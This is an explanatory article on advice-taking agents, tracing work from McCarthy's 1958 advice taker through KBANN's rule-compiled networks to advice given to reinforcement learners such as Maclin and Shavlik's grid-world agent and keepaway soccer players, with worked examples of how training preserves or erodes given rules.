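# Advice-taking agents: giving learned policies explicit rules and verbal advice

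## What it means for an agent to take advice

An advice-taking agent is a program that changes how it acts when someone gives it advice, meaning a general statement about what to do or avoid under stated conditions, such as "keep out of the corridor while the floor is wet". Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1950s. The first designs stored advice as sentences in formal logic, which a person could read, add or delete. Most agents today instead learn their behaviour from rewards or examples. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, which is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Adding advice to a learned policy is difficult because the policy may consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can pick out one that corresponds to a given piece of advice.

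### McCarthy's advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), the computer scientist John McCarthy made the first well-known proposal for a program of this kind, which he called the advice taker. He presented the paper in November 1958 at a National Physical Laboratory symposium in Teddington, England, and the proceedings came out in 1959. In a later note on his publications, McCarthy described it as probably the first paper on logical AI, meaning AI that uses logic to store what a program knows, and not only as the program's subject matter.

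McCarthy expected that people could improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little knowledge of how it worked or what it already knew. Earlier programs had also manipulated formal sentences. The Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Simon and Shaw proved theorems in logic, and Gelernter's program proved theorems in geometry, but the know-how for finding a proof was part of their code. McCarthy wanted to put as much of the know-how as possible in sentences, so that people could add to it.

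McCarthy's reasons came from the limits of the learning programs of the day. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights for various features of a position and remembered positions from which it had lost, but Samuel had foreseen both kinds of change. McCarthy thought no existing scheme could discover something as abstract as "the opposition", a principle about which side has to give way when pieces face each other. A machine could in theory try out arbitrary behaviours, coded as nerve nets (an older name for neural networks), Turing machines or ordinary programs, but interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possible ones. He also thought, as a more serious problem, that small changes of behaviour that a person can state abstractly "do not have simple representations" in any of these codes. He compared this to a genetic code made of blueprints, in which a mutation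 would usually produce a wart, or parts that fail to meet.

The complaint applies almost unchanged to a modern network. It is easy to change a weight, and to compute which direction to change it to fit one more example, but a person can't look through the weights and find a small change that means "keep out of wet corridors". McCarthy concluded that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". This is not true in general, since networks now learn much that nobody could put into a sentence, but it is still a fair description of what a network lacks when someone wants to change one specific habit.

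McCarthy also observed that people program computers mostly with imperatives in a fixed order, but instruct one another mostly with declaratives that describe the situation, plus a few imperatives about what they want. In his view, imperatives run faster because the procedure is already laid out, and they don't require the machine to have any previous knowledge. Declaratives let the machine use what it already knows and work out their logical consequences. Their meaning depends less on their order, so the instructor can add afterthoughts more easily. Their effect also depends less on the state of the system, so the instructor needs to know less about it.

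McCarthy's program would store sentences in memory as list structures. An immediate deduction routine would take a list of premises and write down whatever followed from them in one step, using a single rule of inference that combined substitution for variables with modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B"). Some of the conclusions would be imperatives, which the program would obey, and these could include running the deduction routine again. Running the routine on every sentence in memory would take too long, so other procedures would choose its premises. McCarthy placed the program's intelligence, "if any", in those procedures rather than in the routine.

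He worked through one example. A man sits at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to get to the airport. The particular facts look like this:

- `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)`, `at(airport, county)`
- `walkable(home)`, `drivable(county)`
- `want(at(I, airport))`

McCarthy added some general rules to these. "At" is transitive, so anything at the desk is also at home. Anyone inside a walkable place can walk from one spot in it to another. Anyone at the car can drive it between two spots in a drivable place. After going somewhere, a person is there. If one action makes it possible for a second action to lead to a result, then doing both in order leads to that result. The last rule turns reasoning into action by having the agent do the first action in a sequence that would bring about a wanted result.

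The deduction from these sixteen premises takes eight steps. The man can walk from his desk to the car, because both are at home and home is walkable. He can then drive from home to the airport, because both are in the county. The two-step program "walk, then drive" would therefore get him to the airport, as he wants. The deduction ends with `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, which the program then carries out. The scheme's appeal is that it is easy to amend. Someone who wanted the program to consider cycling as well would only have to add one rule about places fit for cycling.

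All of this assumes that the right sixteen sentences are already on one list. McCarthy tentatively described how the program would collect them. It would keep a "property list", like a file card, for each thing it had information about. It would first look for a card headed `want(at(I, airport))` and, if this was the first such trip, find none. It would then try the more general `want(at(I, x))`, where it would find the rules about walking and driving and an instruction to find out where it is. Then it would try `want(x)`, which would hold general rules about achieving things. He had not worked out the standing orders that would drive this search, and he hoped to formalise the heuristics in another paper before anyone began programming.

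### The objections of 1958

The discussion after the talk went straight to that gap. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, began by saying the paper belonged in a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", then made two lasting objections. One was that a machine holding countless millions of facts would still have to pick out the few that could serve as premises. Many people fail at this, and Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant for whatever problem it was given. He called this 10^10 orders of magnitude harder than finding good heuristics for propositional logic.

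Bar-Hillel also objected that the conclusion does not follow in any serious sense, since it might be cheaper to take a taxi or wiser to cancel the flight. The example leaves out time, though whether the man should walk to his car surely depends on when the plane leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes. He also complained that "at" is not transitive if it means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", since otherwise everything would be next to everything else. Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist, thought this missed the point. He cared about whether McCarthy could make small changes to the program until it worked, which nobody knew yet.

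In his reply, McCarthy said that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. He had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He intended the logic to be faultless, even though nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that the model would have to become more complex, but he believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this level, and that once someone had solved them here, the added complexity would be easy to handle.

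McCarthy has the better argument on soundness. His last rule licenses the first step of any sequence that leads to something wanted, so "walk to the car" does follow. But the taxi example shows that the rule is bad advice, because it ignores cost and alternatives. A program that reasons faultlessly from a careless sentence will still act on the sentence's flaws. McCarthy had no answer on relevance. He explained why he had assumed general rules in memory: with n known places in the county, a machine that stored a separate sentence for each pair it could drive between would need n(n − 1)/2 sentences, and supplying those ready-made would be cheating. That is a sensible reason to store general rules, but it doesn't explain how the machine later finds the right items. The property lists help only if someone has filed every fact under a heading where the program will look.

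### Agents that learn

A learned agent avoids the relevance problem in one way, because it maps the present situation directly to an action without first searching a store of sentences. The standard account of how it learns this mapping is reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) summarises before turning to advice.

A robot that delivers linen in a hospital is at each moment in a state s, which describes its situation, including where it is, what it carries and whether the floor ahead is wet. It chooses an action a, such as going ahead or turning left. The environment then puts it in a new state s′ and gives it a reward r, a number such as +20 for a delivery or −10 for a slip. The policy, written π(s, a), gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible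 over the long run, with a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

Many methods get there by way of Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent with good Q-values can act well by choosing the action with the highest one, apart from an occasional random choice to keep exploring. In the method known as Q-learning the estimates improve after every step by this rule:

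Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in square brackets is a prediction error, equal to the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error the update corrects.

Suppose the robot stands at the entrance to a wet corridor. It values going ahead at 5 and a detour at 3, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It goes ahead and slips, for a reward of −10, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 4. The error is −10 + 3.6 − 5 = −11.4, so the new estimate is 5 − 1.14 = 3.86. That is still more than 3, so the robot will normally choose the wet corridor again next time. A second slip lowers the estimate to about 2.83, and the robot then prefers the detour. Both updates change only one table entry, for one action at one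 spot, so the robot has still learned nothing about the other wet corridors in the building.

A table of this sort becomes impossible when the state is, say, a camera image, because there are far too many images to list. Agents then use a neural network. The network takes in the numbers that describe the state and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The last layer puts out a Q-value or a probability for each action. Training shifts the weights a little at a time. A network of Q-values shifts so as to shrink the prediction error, while a policy-gradient method leaves out Q-values and shifts the weights w directly, so that actions followed by a high total reward G become more probable:

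w ← w + γ^t G ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here t is the number of steps since the start of the run, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the log probability of the action just taken.

Because every state passes through the same weights, what the agent learns in one wet corridor can carry over to another that looks similar. For the same reason, later learning can damage earlier learning, which researchers call interference. Both update rules need a particular state, an action the agent took there and the numerical feedback it received, so neither can take a sentence as input. "Keep out of the corridor while the floor is wet" covers thousands of states, most of which the robot has never visited, and includes no numerical feedback.

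### How advice differs from other teaching

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes information by its source. Someone who eats certain berries and falls ill learns from the environment that they are poisonous. A friend's warning would have given them the same knowledge from an external source, without the illness. Bignold and colleagues think it would needlessly handicap an agent to treat the friend as just another part of the environment and let the agent discover by trial what the friend's words predict. In their framework, the agent starts out knowing that advice is coming, what it means and how to use it. Much of the work of building an advice-taking agent goes into making this large assumption true.

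Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task, which excludes demonstration. They divide advice into general and contextual. General advice is self-contained, so people can give it before learning begins; it covers constraints, if-then rules and step-by-step plans. Contextual advice depends on when the teacher gives it, and includes guidance about the next action and feedback about the last one. Feedback is evaluative if it only grades the action and corrective if it also names a better one.

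Their definition of advice is broader than the ordinary one and includes even a shout of "bad!" The narrower sense, a general statement that includes the conditions under which it applies, matches what they call general advice. The difference matters in practice because each kind of signal leaves out different information, which the learner must work out.

| Signal | What the robot receives | What it still has to work out |
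|---|---|---|
| Reward | −10 after a slip | Which earlier action led to the slip, and where else the same would happen |
| Demonstration | A person steers it round the wet corridor | Which feature of the scene was the reason for the detour |
| Evaluative feedback | "Bad", as it enters the corridor | What was bad, and what would have been better |
| Corrective feedback | "You should have turned left" | In which other places left is the right choice |
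| Guidance | "Turn left now" | When to turn left without the prompt |
| General advice | "Keep out of the corridor while the floor is wet" | What a wet floor looks like to its sensors, and how else to reach the ward |

In the first five rows, the learner has to guess the rule behind the instance. With general advice, the learner has the rule but must connect its words to states and actions, which is a different kind of difficulty that more training runs do not automatically remove.

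In practice, advice overlaps with rewards and demonstrations. A designer can turn a sentence into a reward, and some researchers have counted demonstrations as advice. Najar and Chetouani list four stages at which advice can enter a learner: the reward, the value estimates, the policy and the final choice of action. Bignold and colleagues also distinguish systems that keep the advice in a separate model for later decisions from those that discard it after use.

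### From a sentence to an action

About twenty years passed between McCarthy's talk and serious attempts to build what he had described. Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow broke the task into steps in 1981, in connection with what Najar and Chetouani call the first advice-taking system that anyone implemented, a card-playing program. With some detail from *Automated Advice Taking*, a page of lecture notes from Cardiff University, the steps are these:

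1. Obtain the advice. The system may simply receive it, or it may find a shortcoming in its own knowledge and ask for a remedy.
2. Interpret it, which means translating the words into an internal representation.
3. Operationalise it, that is, turn the representation into a form that the learner can execute or train on.
4. Integrate it with what the system already knows, while watching for side effects such as redundancy and contradiction.
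5. Evaluate it, by checking whether the new knowledge contains errors and whether it helps.

The system can go through the steps more than once. The third step is the least obvious, and it took up much of the early research. *Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979) describes it as transforming expressions that are well defined but not effective into ones that a machine can execute. Its examples come from Hearts, a card game in which each player puts down one card per round, the highest card of the suit that was led takes all the cards, and players try not to take the ones that carry penalty points. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983) gives the example of advice not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. The advice is clear, but players cannot apply it directly because they cannot see their opponents' hands. Any usable version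 has to replace the hidden fact with something visible, such as a count of how many cards of the suit have already appeared.

Another Cardiff page, *Example Learning System*, describes how a program called FOO (First Operational Operationaliser) turned the advice "avoid taking points" into a rule it could follow. A person first wrote the advice as a formal expression, so FOO did not have to interpret English. FOO then replaced "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions, which gave roughly "bring it about that I take no points during a sequence in which every player plays a card and the winner takes the trick". It examined each part of the sequence and kept only the taking of the trick, since nobody takes points by playing a card. By matching "the winner takes these cards" against "I take a point card", it found that the bad outcome occurs when I win a trick that contains points, so the advice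 became "do not win a trick that has points". A player still could not use this, because players have to choose a card before knowing who will win. After a few more steps, FOO arrived at a rule it could follow: when playing in the suit that was led, play a low card if the trick may contain points.

That rule is weaker than the original advice. A low card can still win if everyone else plays lower, and the rule doesn't cover what to lead. Some loss is hard to avoid when the advice refers to facts that the agent cannot observe. Mostow's later system, BAR, could also turn the same advice into very different procedures depending on which transformations it applied, and it relied on a user to choose among the plans. So two agents can each translate the same advice reasonably and still behave differently.

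In an agent that learns, an "executable form" may be a change to the weights of a network, an extra reward, a filter on its actions or, for a language model, more text in its input. Najar and Chetouani observe that work on such agents often combines operationalising, integrating and evaluating into one process, which they call shaping. This is convenient for the designer, but it makes failures harder to trace. If the linen robot keeps slipping, an observer can't tell from the slips alone whether the advice was badly translated, clashed with what the robot had already learned, or was wrong to begin with.

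### Four tests of uptake

An agent's uptake of advice is how much the advice changes what the agent does. There are four tests for it, and an agent can pass some while failing others.

The first test is immediate effect, meaning that the agent's behavior changes when the advice arrives, without a long period of further training. A robot told to keep out of wet corridors, for example, should take a detour on its next run. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, report something close to this for an agent that learned from both reward and advice. Good advice raised its expected reward at whatever stage of training they gave it. However, a gain in reward is weaker evidence of immediate effect than a change in the next action, because reinforcement learning continues to refine the advice after it arrives.

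Reach to new cases means that the advice governs every situation it covers, including ones that played no part in the teaching. The robot should avoid wet corridors even on a floor where it has never worked, and keep using dry ones. If it now refuses all corridors, it has understood the advice poorly, even though its behaviour has changed a good deal.

Advice persists if the agent keeps following it over time and through further learning. For example, the robot still goes round the wet floor after ten thousand more deliveries with rewards for speed. For agents that act on advice only while someone keeps supplying it, a stricter test is to stop supplying it and see whether the behaviour lasts.

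Advice is correctable if a person can revise or withdraw it and get only the change they wanted. If the robot is told that the hospital's new flooring is safe when wet, for example, it should go back to using the corridor and do nothing else differently. Maclin and Shavlik found that a second round of advice could bring further gains, but adding good advice is easier than withdrawing bad advice. Even the advice taker would have had trouble with this. McCarthy counted the ability to add afterthoughts among the advantages of declarative sentences, but an afterthought that makes an exception is harder to add than one that introduces a new possibility, like the rule about cycling. In ordinary deduction an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, so if someone adds "the car has a flat tyre", the program still sends its owner to the car. Somebody has to find the rule about driving and rewrite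 it, which they can do only because the rule exists as a sentence in a list.

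## Rules compiled into a network's weights

A designer can set a neural network's initial weights so that it behaves as if it had already learned a rule. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 how simple threshold units can carry out logical operations such as AND and OR, so a designer can build a network that implements a set of if-then rules. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, took such networks and trained them on examples. Their system, KBANN, classifies examples rather than choosing actions, but Maclin and Shavlik built their advice-taking agent on it, and it is simple enough to show exactly what happens to a rule in the weights.

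Towell and Shavlik wanted to combine hand-written rules with learning from examples, because these two ways of making a classifier have roughly opposite faults. Hand-written rules are almost never complete and correct, and as they multiply, the effect of changing one becomes hard to predict. Programs that learn only from examples need a great many of them and easily pick up on irrelevant features. Their method, KBANN, therefore starts from rules that are only approximately correct and uses examples to repair them.

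### How KBANN builds the network

A person writes each rule as a conclusion followed by its conditions. The linen robot's rule about wet corridors would be `avoid :- corridor, wet`. The conclusion becomes a unit in the network, and each condition becomes a weighted link into that unit. Outside facts, such as sensor readings, become input units, final conclusions become output units, and intermediate conclusions become hidden units.

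Each unit subtracts a threshold θ (Towell and Shavlik call it a bias) from the weighted sum of its inputs and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − θ))

An output near 1 stands for "true" and one near 0 for "false". KBANN gives every condition the same weight ω, normally 4, which Towell and Shavlik found to work well in practice. A condition with "not" in front of it gets −ω. The threshold then determines which logical operation the unit computes:

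- For AND, with P conditions that must be true, θ = (P − ½)ω.
- For OR, θ = ω/2.

The robot's rule has two conditions, so θ = 1.5 × 4 = 6. When both hold, the sum is 8, which is 2 above the threshold, and the unit outputs 0.88. When only one holds, the sum is 4, which is 2 below the threshold, and the unit outputs 0.12. An exception is easy to add at this stage. If the new flooring is safe when wet, the rule becomes `avoid :- corridor, wet, not(new_floor)`. The threshold stays at 6, and the new floor contributes −4, which lowers the output to 0.12.

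When several rules have the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and joins these units with an OR. Suppose one rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another requires 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven links ran into one unit, no threshold would let either full set activate it and still reject a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7.

The network now gives the same answers as the rules, but it cannot learn anything they leave out. KBANN therefore adds input units for features that an expert thinks may matter, plus extra hidden units if the user asks for them. It groups the units into levels by their distance from the inputs and adds links with a weight of zero between neighbouring levels. Finally, it adds a small random number to every weight, because units that start out identical would otherwise stay identical. These changes don't noticeably affect the answers, so the network still follows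 the rules before any training.

Unlike the sentences in McCarthy's advice taker, KBANN's rules cannot contain variables, so they can generalize only through the network's inputs. The robot will follow its rule on an unfamiliar floor only if it has inputs that represent "corridor" and "wet" there too.

### What training does to a rule

KBANN trains the network with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. It adjusts the weights that came from rules in the same way as any others. The table below shows the robot's unit as compiled and after two changes that training might make.

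| Corridor ahead | Floor wet | As compiled | Weight on "wet" cut to 1.5 | Threshold cut to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| yes | no | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| no | yes | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| no | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In the fourth column, the sum with both conditions true is only 5.5, below the threshold of 6. The unit's output never exceeds 0.38, so the rule no longer works, although both links are still there. In the last column, the AND has become an OR, and the robot would avoid every corridor, wet or dry. Someone looking at the network would see only one changed number.

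Towell and Shavlik had to make it easier for training to change the rules. A network built from rules starts with outputs near 0 or 1, even where the rules are wrong. Under the usual squared-error measure, the correction to an output unit is proportional to (d − a) × a(1 − a), where a is the output and d is the right answer. The factor a(1 − a) is nearly 0 when a is close to 0 or 1. For an output of 0.02 that should have been 1, the correction is about 0.02. They switched to cross-entropy error, which removes that factor and raises the correction to about 0.98. Training can then fix a wrong rule quickly, but a run of misleading examples can also quickly alter a correct one.

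They also described a way to hold the rules in place, by adding a penalty for moving weights away from their initial values:

penalty = λ Σ (ω − ω₀)² / (1 + (ω − ω₀)²)

Here ω₀ is the weight that the rule originally set, and λ controls how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the examples. The penalty for any one weight cannot exceed λ. The penalty for the weight that fell from 4 to 1.5 is already 86% of this maximum, so moving the weight further adds little to the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages small drift more than it prevents the loss of a rule. Towell and Shavlik valued it mainly for keeping trained networks readable, but did not use it in their reported experiments.

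A stricter option is to freeze the weights. Towell and Shavlik did this in one of their networks, fixing the thresholds and incoming links of a few units that held definitions. This preserves what each unit computes, but if its outgoing links can still change, training can remove its influence on the rest of the network.

### The promoter test

The best-known test of KBANN was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. The examples were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague, Michiel Noordewier, derived 14 rules from the biological literature. They required "contact", meaning certain patterns about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and "conformation", a further set of patterns.

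The rules alone were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, 53 of them wrongly. After training on 80 examples, KBANN misclassified 7.5% of unseen sequences, or about two in a test set of 26. FOCL, a program that edits the rules directly as logic, had an error rate of 14.2% with the same number of examples. An ordinary network with random initial weights had an error rate about four percentage points higher than KBANN's with 80 examples, and about 20 points higher with few examples. KBANN needed only some 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

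Towell and Shavlik checked where the advantage came from. A network with the same layout as KBANN's but random weights did no better than an ordinary one. Connecting an ordinary network mainly to the inputs that the rules mentioned recovered only part of the gain. So the advantage came from the content of the rules, not just from their structure or the inputs they mentioned.

In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega showed that the rules needed only small changes to work. Ortega dropped the conformation condition, which left 49 errors, and then allowed mismatched letters in the remaining patterns, without any learning. Allowing one mismatch per pattern left 28 errors, and allowing two left 7. Allowing three raised the errors to 16, because sequences that were not promoters began to match. These counts are not a fair test of prediction, because each number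 of mismatches was tried on all 106 sequences. But when a program chose the number from just 10 examples, it classified 88.7% of unseen sequences correctly.

A KBANN unit can make the same adjustment by lowering its threshold. For example, the pattern TTGACA has six conditions, which give a threshold of 22. If training lowers the threshold to 14, any four matching letters are enough for an output of 0.88. This is an ideal refinement because the unit still responds to the pattern the biologists described, only less strictly. The promoter test was therefore a favourable case for KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik noted works best with rules that are too specific. The promoter rules were too specific, though nobody had chosen them for that reason.

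They also damaged the rules to see how much error the method could tolerate. The network still beat an ordinary one with up to 10% of the rules missing, but reversing 30% of the conditions made it worse than having no rules. They concluded that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false." Adding one irrelevant condition for every two real ones did little harm. Adding whole random rules also made little difference, but that result means less because such a rule would match only about one sequence in 256 and probably never applied.

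Their second test was to find the places where a cell cuts unneeded pieces out of a gene's message. KBANN was again well ahead of the ordinary network with few examples, but it was two percentage points behind with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules may have kept the network from reaching a very different and better solution, which would mean that poor advice can also last too long.

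### Reading the rules back out

Training changes rules without leaving a readable record, so researchers looked for ways to translate the trained network back into sentences. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) describes a cycle of inserting rules, refining them and extracting the refined rules. In principle, a person could then check how training had changed the advice.

The direct way to extract rules from a network is to list every combination of inputs that pushes a unit over its threshold and write each one as a rule. The number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of weights. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik instead relied on the tendency of weights in a network built from rules to fall into a few groups of similar size. Conditions with similar weights are interchangeable, so a single rule such as "at least N of these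 M conditions hold" can often describe a whole unit. They found that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network itself, and better than those from a program that refined symbolic rules directly.

Extraction also showed that training had removed part of the biologists' advice. Ortega reports that none of the rules extracted from KBANN's early promoter networks mentioned conformation, although the original rules had required it. Another program, EITHER, also dropped the condition, and an expert in the field supported leaving it out. No one could have identified the missing condition from the fall in errors alone.

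The method works well only if the weights stay in their groups, which is much less likely in a network that did not start from rules. Shavlik also points out that the extracted sentences use the labels people gave the hidden units at the start, which are accurate only if training has not changed what each unit represents. Networks often spread one concept over several units, or use one unit for several concepts. The unit called "avoid" might then respond partly to crowded lifts, so deleting it to withdraw the advice about wet corridors would also change how the robot behaves near lifts.

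### Advice during reinforcement learning

KBANN takes all its rules at the start. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, extended the idea to an agent that is already learning from reward. The agent is a Q-learner whose Q-values come from a neural network, and a person watching it can offer a suggestion at any time.

The person writes the advice in a small programming language. Nandivada (2000) gives samples of it in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture on the 1994 paper. An IF statement gives conditions and an action. In one sample, if an enemy is close by to the west and an obstacle is close by to the north, the agent should follow a two-step plan of moving east, then north. A WHEN statement combined with REPEAT produces a loop. If the agent is surrounded, an enemy is near and there is room to push east, it should keep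 pushing and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

A compiler turns each piece of advice into new hidden units and adds them to the network alongside the old ones. Links from the sensors let the new units compute the advice's conditions, as in KBANN, and links to the outputs raise the Q-values of the recommended actions. The agent still compares the Q-values of all its actions, so it can still choose a different action.

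A plan with several steps needs memory, since an ordinary network responds only to its current inputs. Maclin and Shavlik provided it by feeding some of the network's activity back in as input at the next step. For the two-step plan, the first new unit comes on when the enemy and the obstacle are in the right places, and it favours moving east. At the next step, the network receives two extra inputs, one showing that this unit was on and one showing that the agent just moved east. A second new unit comes on when both inputs are on, and it favours moving north. A loop works the same way, with another unit that restarts the sequence after each round if the conditions still hold.

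### The grid-world experiments

Maclin and Shavlik tested the agent in a simple video game. It could move or push in four directions or do nothing, and it met enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. Its inputs gave the proportion of each surrounding sector that each type of object occupied. Some agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice, and trained for another 2,000. Others trained for all 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada tabulates the averages:

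| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four kinds of advice raised the total by 30% to 52%, and the differences from the baseline were significant at the 99% level. The other columns are better evidence that the agents used the content of the advice. Agents given advice about eliminating enemies captured nearly three times as many enemies as the baseline agents, and more than any other group. Agents given advice about being surrounded survived the longest. A general boost to learning would not explain why these two groups each did best on the measure their advice addressed.

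These differences remained after 2,000 more training episodes, so the advice had persisted. But the training was on the same game, and the rewards favoured the advised behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether advice persists when the rewards are neutral or discourage that behaviour.

A second experiment gave agents advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, and they ended up with about the same reinforcement in each case. A partly trained network was evidently no worse at absorbing advice than a fresh one. Maclin and Shavlik also reported in their 1996 paper that their method outperformed a naive technique for using advice.

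The design relies on learning to correct bad advice. Nandivada describes Q-learning as the step that evaluates the advice and will "wash out" whatever is poor. Disappointing results lower the Q-value of the advised action, just as slips lowered the linen robot's estimate for the wet corridor. The person watching can also retract advice or counteract it with more. This was a sensible safeguard for a system that anyone could advise, and it meant that advisers didn't have to get every detail right.

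### Refining advice and removing it

Maclin and Shavlik write that later reinforcement learning "further integrates and refines the advice". The same updates can also remove the advice, and the method has no test for when refinement has become removal.

For example, suppose the linen robot again assigns a value of 5 to going ahead into a wet corridor and 3 to the detour. A new advice unit outputs 0.88 when it detects a wet corridor, and its link to the detour has a weight of 4. This adds about 3.5 to the detour's value, raising it to 6.5, so the robot takes the detour the first time the advice applies.

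Now suppose the detour is really worth only 3 in reward. Each detour produces a negative prediction error, which reduces the weight on the link. With a learning rate of 0.1 and only that weight changing, the detour's estimated value falls below 5 after eight detours. The robot then goes back to the wet corridor and rarely takes the detour, so it gathers little new evidence that could restore the advice.

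The detour might be worth so little for at least two different reasons. The floor may not be slippery, in which case the advice was mistaken and the robot has learned something useful. Or the trolley may leave wet tracks on which visitors slip, and nobody included their falls in the reward. The advice was then correct and important, but the robot receives the same rewards in both cases, so its weights change in the same way.

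The method is therefore well suited to advice about how to earn the reward, which can be tested by experience. It is poorly suited to advice that people give because the reward leaves something out, since the advice only sets starting values that experience overwrites, even without damage from training on unrelated tasks. The adviser could watch for lapses and repeat the advice, but training could change the new units in the same way. Freezing the link would stop the erosion, but it would also preserve a wrong rule, and training could still adjust other weights to override the rule.

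### Starting a deep policy from rules

*Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2021) applies the same approach to more recent reinforcement learning with ProLoNets, which turn a person's rules into a neural decision tree. An ordinary decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at an action. In the neural version, the answer to each question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on weights, so training can adjust it. The rules determine the tree's layout and initial weights, and policy-gradient updates then change the weights in response to reward.

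Silva and Gombolay tested the design on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems, and on two modified tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. It did better than ordinary and recurrent networks and methods that used imitation or other prior knowledge. People with no special training could also supply the rules. Trees built from their rules began with over 80% more expected reward than the baselines and had over 60% more after training.

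The lead before training is strong evidence that the rules take effect immediately, since the tree acts on them before it has received any reward. The trained trees may keep their lead because they still follow the rules, or because the rules brought the agent early on to parts of the game where it could learn something better and then drop the rules. Expected reward cannot distinguish these explanations. That would require comparing the tests in the trained tree with the ones people first wrote, or putting the agent in situations where following the rules lowers its reward.

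## Rules kept beside the learned policy

Designers can also keep a rule in written form, outside the learned policy, and connect the two. Training then cannot overwrite the rule, and a person can read, edit or delete it at any time. How strongly the rule affects the agent's behavior depends on the connection. In some designs, the rule only adds to an action's score, and the learner can cancel the addition. In others, the agent cannot carry out an action that the rule forbids.

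### A vote on each action

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) gave advice to players in keepaway, a practice game in simulated robot soccer. Three keepers try to keep the ball inside a 20-metre square while two takers chase it. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a teammate. Keepers earn a constant reward for every time step, so the value they learn for an action approximates how long the episode will last.

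A separate "advice unit" holds rules written in CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated teams, and checks their conditions at every decision. When a rule applies, the unit adds 2.0 to the learned value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from the value of one it advises against. The keeper then normally picks the action with the highest total.

The longer-term aim was to take advice in English. Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote English versions of 500 CLANG rules from a coaching competition and trained a parser on the pairs. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", the parser turns "player 2 has the ball" into a condition and "pass to player 10" into an action, then joins them into a rule. It translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly, and most of the others mostly correctly. The soccer experiments used advice already in CLANG,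 so they didn't test how much translation errors would hurt performance.

The four pieces of advice were first thoughts from watching the players train. Each ran in five trials and stayed active throughout:

| Advice | Content | Result against no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep the ball if no opponent is within 8 m | Consistently longer episodes |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if it has no opponents | Longer episodes |
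| Lane | Pass if no opponent stands in the triangle between passer and receiver | Longer episodes, but a smaller gain |
| Edge | Don't pass to a teammate in the same 5 m strip along the side | No consistent benefit |

Hold and Quadrant made the keepers better but didn't make them learn faster, which is surprising because advice would seem to give them a head start. The Quadrant rule may have added information that the learner lacked, since the advice unit has access to the full state of the game, while the learned values depend on only 13 distances and angles. That can't explain the benefit of the Hold rule, because the distance it uses, to the nearest opponent, is one of the 13.

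Keepers given two or more pieces of advice beat those given none, but they typically did worse than those given one. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect that conflicting rules cancel each other out. If Hold and Lane both apply, holding and passing each gain 2.0, and the gap between them stays the same.

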